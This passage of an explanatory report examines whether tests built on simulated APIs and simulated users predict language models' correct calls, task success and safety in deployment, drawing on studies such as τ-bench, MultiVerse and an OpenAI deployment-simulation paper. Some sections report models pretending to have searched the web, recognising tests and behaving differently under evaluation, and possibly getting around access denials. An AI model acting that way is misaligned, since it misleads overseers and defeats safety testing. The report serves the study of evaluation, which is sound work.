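| The model is safe to connect | The test includes situations in which the model could do harm, and the model acts in them as it would with real patients |

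### Will the model form correct calls?

A model sees an API only as text, so if it fills in arguments correctly from an imitation specification, it will probably do so from a similar real one. It is less certain that the live service will treat the call as the imitation did. *ClawsBench* compared its imitations of Slack and four Google applications with requests and replies from real accounts. It fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug in the imitations and documented 65 quirks of the real APIs. All five services have public documentation. A closed service probably has quirks too, but an outsider has no recordings of real requests and replies that would reveal them.

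Updates can also change what a call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, a website where programmers store code in folders called repositories. GitHub's MCP server accepts a call that supplies only a name (invented here):

```json
{"name": "create_repository", "arguments": {"name": "ward-3-scripts"}}
```

Version 1.3 of the server creates a public repository, but version 1.4 creates a private one. The server for Microsoft's Azure cloud changed in a similar way between two test releases. When a call left out the public internet access setting, the older release allowed access and the newer one blocked it.

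A test that imitates the newer version could therefore pass a call that would expose data on a system still running the older one. Adding `private: true` to the GitHub call created a private repository in both versions, so a model that states such settings explicitly is less vulnerable to the change. Evaluators could give credit for this, but not if they compare only the final state.

### Will the better model in the test be better in use?

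Faults in a virtual API do less damage to a comparison of models than to a predicted success rate, because they may affect all the models alike. Suppose model A beats model B in the test and both do worse in deployment. A stays ahead as long as:

```
A's test score − B's test score  >  A's fall in deployment − B's fall in deployment
```

Two models' scores can fall by different amounts for reasons unrelated to ability. If a simulator wrongly rejects 2% of valid calls at random, a model that makes 10 calls per task avoids false rejections in 82% of tasks, while one that makes 20 avoids them in only 67%. The second model may make more calls because it checks its work, which would be an advantage with a real service.

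In *MultiVerse*, the ranking of the models changed very little between harnesses. Of 264 pairwise comparisons, 251 had the same result as in the bare harness. But every harness used the same simulated services, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold with real ones. The comparison of MirrorAPI with live APIs is more relevant, but it covered only three models and mostly used APIs that the simulator had been trained on.

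How people reach a model can matter more. Evaluators usually send requests through the provider's API, while most people use a chat product such as ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions and settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same questions both ways. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points for individual systems.

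The order of the systems also changed. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) averaged 0.52 over nine sets of questions. It was lowest where the systems' scores were closest. On MMLU, a general knowledge test on which they all scored about 92–96%, the correlation was 0.11. On a harder knowledge test with scores from 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. A wide lead is therefore much more likely to carry over than a narrow one.

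These were ordinary questions, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues switched off tools wherever they could, so the gap may differ in size for tool calls. They also couldn't confirm that a provider runs exactly the same model behind its API and its chat product. When they gave the API publicly circulated copies of the chat products' hidden instructions, its answers became less consistent, like the chat products', but the gap in accuracy barely changed. The API score is the right one for a hospital that builds its own software on the API, but the gap matters if the staff will use the chat product.

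### Will it complete the same share of real tasks?

Predicting how a model will do in deployment depends on the most assumptions, starting with the choice of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on AutomationBench's simple tasks and 1.5% on its hard ones, though both used the same kind of simulated applications. Yu, Liu and colleagues based the tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* on how people talk to assistants, combining several requests, spreading their intentions over several messages and mixing instructions with small talk. None of the 57 models they tested got more than 15% right. A hospital could use one of these figures to estimate a model's success rate only if its staff made the same mix of requests as the test.

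#### Real and simulated users

τ-bench normally has a language model play the customer of an airline or a shop. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, published in March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer instead. They covered all 165 tasks three times, with different people each time. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

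GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following the task instructions.

The simulated customers were more helpful than people. 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

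Better instructions may not solve this. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, measured separately for easier and harder tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points.

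Real customers may be even harder to serve than these participants, who were playing a role and had no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the conversations in which a language model judged that the participant had played the role well, which may have removed some confused or careless people.

Simulated users don't make every task easier, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o had attempted each task five times with a simulated customer, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. When Americans played the customer, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed, but only 39.0% of the time on those it had passed three times out of five.

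Chance could explain part of the first result. An agent that usually fails a task but sometimes passes it can easily fail five times in a row, and will then seem to improve when someone tries the task again. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second result, because GPT-4o averaged 67.8% on all the retail tasks, and repeating a test tends to move a score toward the average. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

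The success rate also depended on who the customer was. Among the American participants, it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 points, though the smaller group had only 22 people. When a model played the customer, the agent's score on all the retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

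Some simulated users lower scores by making mistakes. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had two annotators check each of 200 conversations for errors by the simulated customer:

| Field | Conversations | With any error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecoms | 50 | 16% | 6% |

The airline and retail customers came from the original τ-bench. The telecoms customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools. If the agent asks what the status bar shows, the answer comes from the phone's data, so the customer is less able to make something up. This clearly reduced errors overall, but the last column is based on only three telecoms conversations, too few to show that the most serious errors became rarer.

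MultiVerse restricts its simulated user to answering questions and correcting wrong details. Reviewers found that it followed its instructions in 97 of 100 conversations. But a simulated user can reliably follow instructions and still behave unlike a real person, as the polite customers in τ-bench do.

Faults that raise a score can offset faults that lower it. Suppose cooperative users would raise a model's success rate from 60% to 70%, but the simulator also makes the task impossible in 13% of conversations. The score would then be about 61%, close to the original 60% despite both faults. A simulator that rejects valid calls, like the imitation of Lark that Wang and colleagues based only on documentation, also lowers the score.

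#### Outages, refusals and the standard of success

Several tests use deliberately unreliable tools, but they don't show how often real services fail. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), each call has a 40% chance of one of nine faults, such as a timeout, an out-of-date reply or a wrong fact, with at most five faults per task. The paper calls this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real failure rates. Someone with the live service's logs could replace these invented rates with real ones.

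The type of fault matters as well as the rate. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), three simple baseline agents completed a quarter of the tasks overall, but none of those with rate limits or refused permissions. Clear error messages in a test may also make recovery easier than it would be with a real service. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) returns a fixed message for each fault, and its message for a refused login includes the reason, "invalid or expired" credentials. Real messages are often less helpful, such as the bare code 400 that one vendor returned for too many requests.

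A test may also define success differently from the people who use the model. Participants in the 451-person study said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it scored as successes were unsuccessful or only partly successful. If these shares apply to the same conversations as the 63.6% success rate, participants' judgments differed from τ-bench's scores on nearly half of them, even though the overall success rates were only about five percentage points apart.

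Neither standard is always right. A participant has no copy of the correct database and may believe an agent that wrongly claims to have finished. But a customer may also be satisfied with a solution that the program didn't allow for. When an agent correctly refuses a request, the program may score a success while the customer reports that the task wasn't completed.

#### Correcting the score with a few real trials

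An organisation with limited access to the live service can run a small number of tasks both there and in the simulator. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers AI for physical systems such as robots, describes a method of this kind called SureSim. SureSim uses the paired trials to correct the average from a much larger number of simulated runs. If the simulator is consistently too easy, the difference between the paired results shows by how much.

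The benefit depends on whether the simulator predicts which tasks will succeed. In the simplest version of this method, with a very large number of simulated runs, the standard error of the corrected success rate is about:

```
√( p(1 − p)(1 − r²) / n )
```

Here *p* is the real success rate, *n* is the number of paired tasks, and *r* is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. With 50 real trials and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 6.9 points without simulation. Adding simulation lowers it to 3.0 points if *r* is 0.9, but only to 6.6 if *r* is 0.3. Similarly, in SureSim's results, simulated runs added no precision to the real trials when the correlation was low.

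### Is the system safe to connect?

A high success rate is poor evidence that harm will be rare. Even if a model takes no harmful action in 400 independent test tasks, the true rate could be up to about 0.75% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At 1,000 real tasks a day, that would be seven or eight harmful actions. The test must also contain opportunities for harm. If every user of a virtual hospital can read every record, the test can't show whether a model would try to get around a denial of access.

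Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeated the measurement on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

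The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

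Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, even though OpenAI operates the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the version in use. Simulating tools is also difficult, because a new model may make calls that the old one never made.

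To test simulated tools, they used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 played the tools, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 had to tell the real continuation of a session from the simulated one. With no extra information for the tool simulator, the second copy mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about as often as by guessing, once the simulator had four aids:

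- the original session
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time
- a database of earlier calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

This is encouraging for companies that want to test a new model on their own systems, but an outsider imitating a closed service has none of the four. Even for an insider, a realistic continuation can still contain a wrong reply, and a small error about permissions or side effects could matter a lot for safety.

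### Do models act differently in a test?

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of the records in each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Its reasoning mentioned obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Virtual APIs can also contain clues. A warning in ClawsBench that authentication is disabled led GPT-5.4 to stop work in one harness.

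A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or act differently as a result. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of attempts, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Such thoughts also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues found no such thoughts in tests of ability. Test recognition is therefore a more serious problem for predicting safety than for predicting correct calls or completed tasks.

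Replaying real conversations considerably reduced test recognition. GPT-5.2 identified replayed conversations as tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Newer models may detect subtler clues that they are being tested.

A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model might misbehave if it believes nothing in the test is real.

### The case for simulation

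Testing on the live service would not remove all these doubts, because a result from one hospital may not apply to another. Even companies with full access may be unable to test safely. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, live business tools often have no separate copy for testing.

A simulator makes comparisons repeatable and lets evaluators create situations that would be rare or dangerous in real life. For example, months might pass before a hospital's booking system reports an error for an appointment it has actually saved, and the hospital shouldn't cause this deliberately with real patients.

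Defenders of simulation can also argue that a model's failures are informative even when its successes aren't, because a model that fails with cooperative users and tidy replies is unlikely to do better in harder conditions. This is a good argument when the model caused the failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The simulated customer alone caused 40% of the failures in the simulated conversations, so a developer who blamed the agent for every failure would often try to fix the wrong thing.

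This problem grows as models improve. Suppose a simulated user makes the task impossible in 13% of conversations. If a model fails 30% of the remaining tasks through its own mistakes, the simulator causes a third of all its failures. If a better model fails only 5% of them, the simulator causes three quarters of its failures.

Some simulator faults are hard to spot in the records. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan, who made tools fail in different ways and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. If a simulator invents a wrong appointment time, the model will probably accept it and continue. Someone reading only the final answer would blame the model for the simulator's error.

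Evaluators can rule out many of these cases. MultiVerse's developers rerun attempts interrupted by a server or provider fault, and they count refusals and malformed output as the model's failures. At least one attempt succeeded on 394 of their 396 public tasks, which is good evidence that nearly all the tasks are possible. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) scores records of attempts for problems with access to required tools, on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that missing tools led to failure.

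Failures are most convincing when the mistake doesn't depend on a doubtful reply from the virtual API. In MultiVerse's bakery task, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed quantities that only the customer knew, which would have been a mistake even with a more faithful imitation of the order system.
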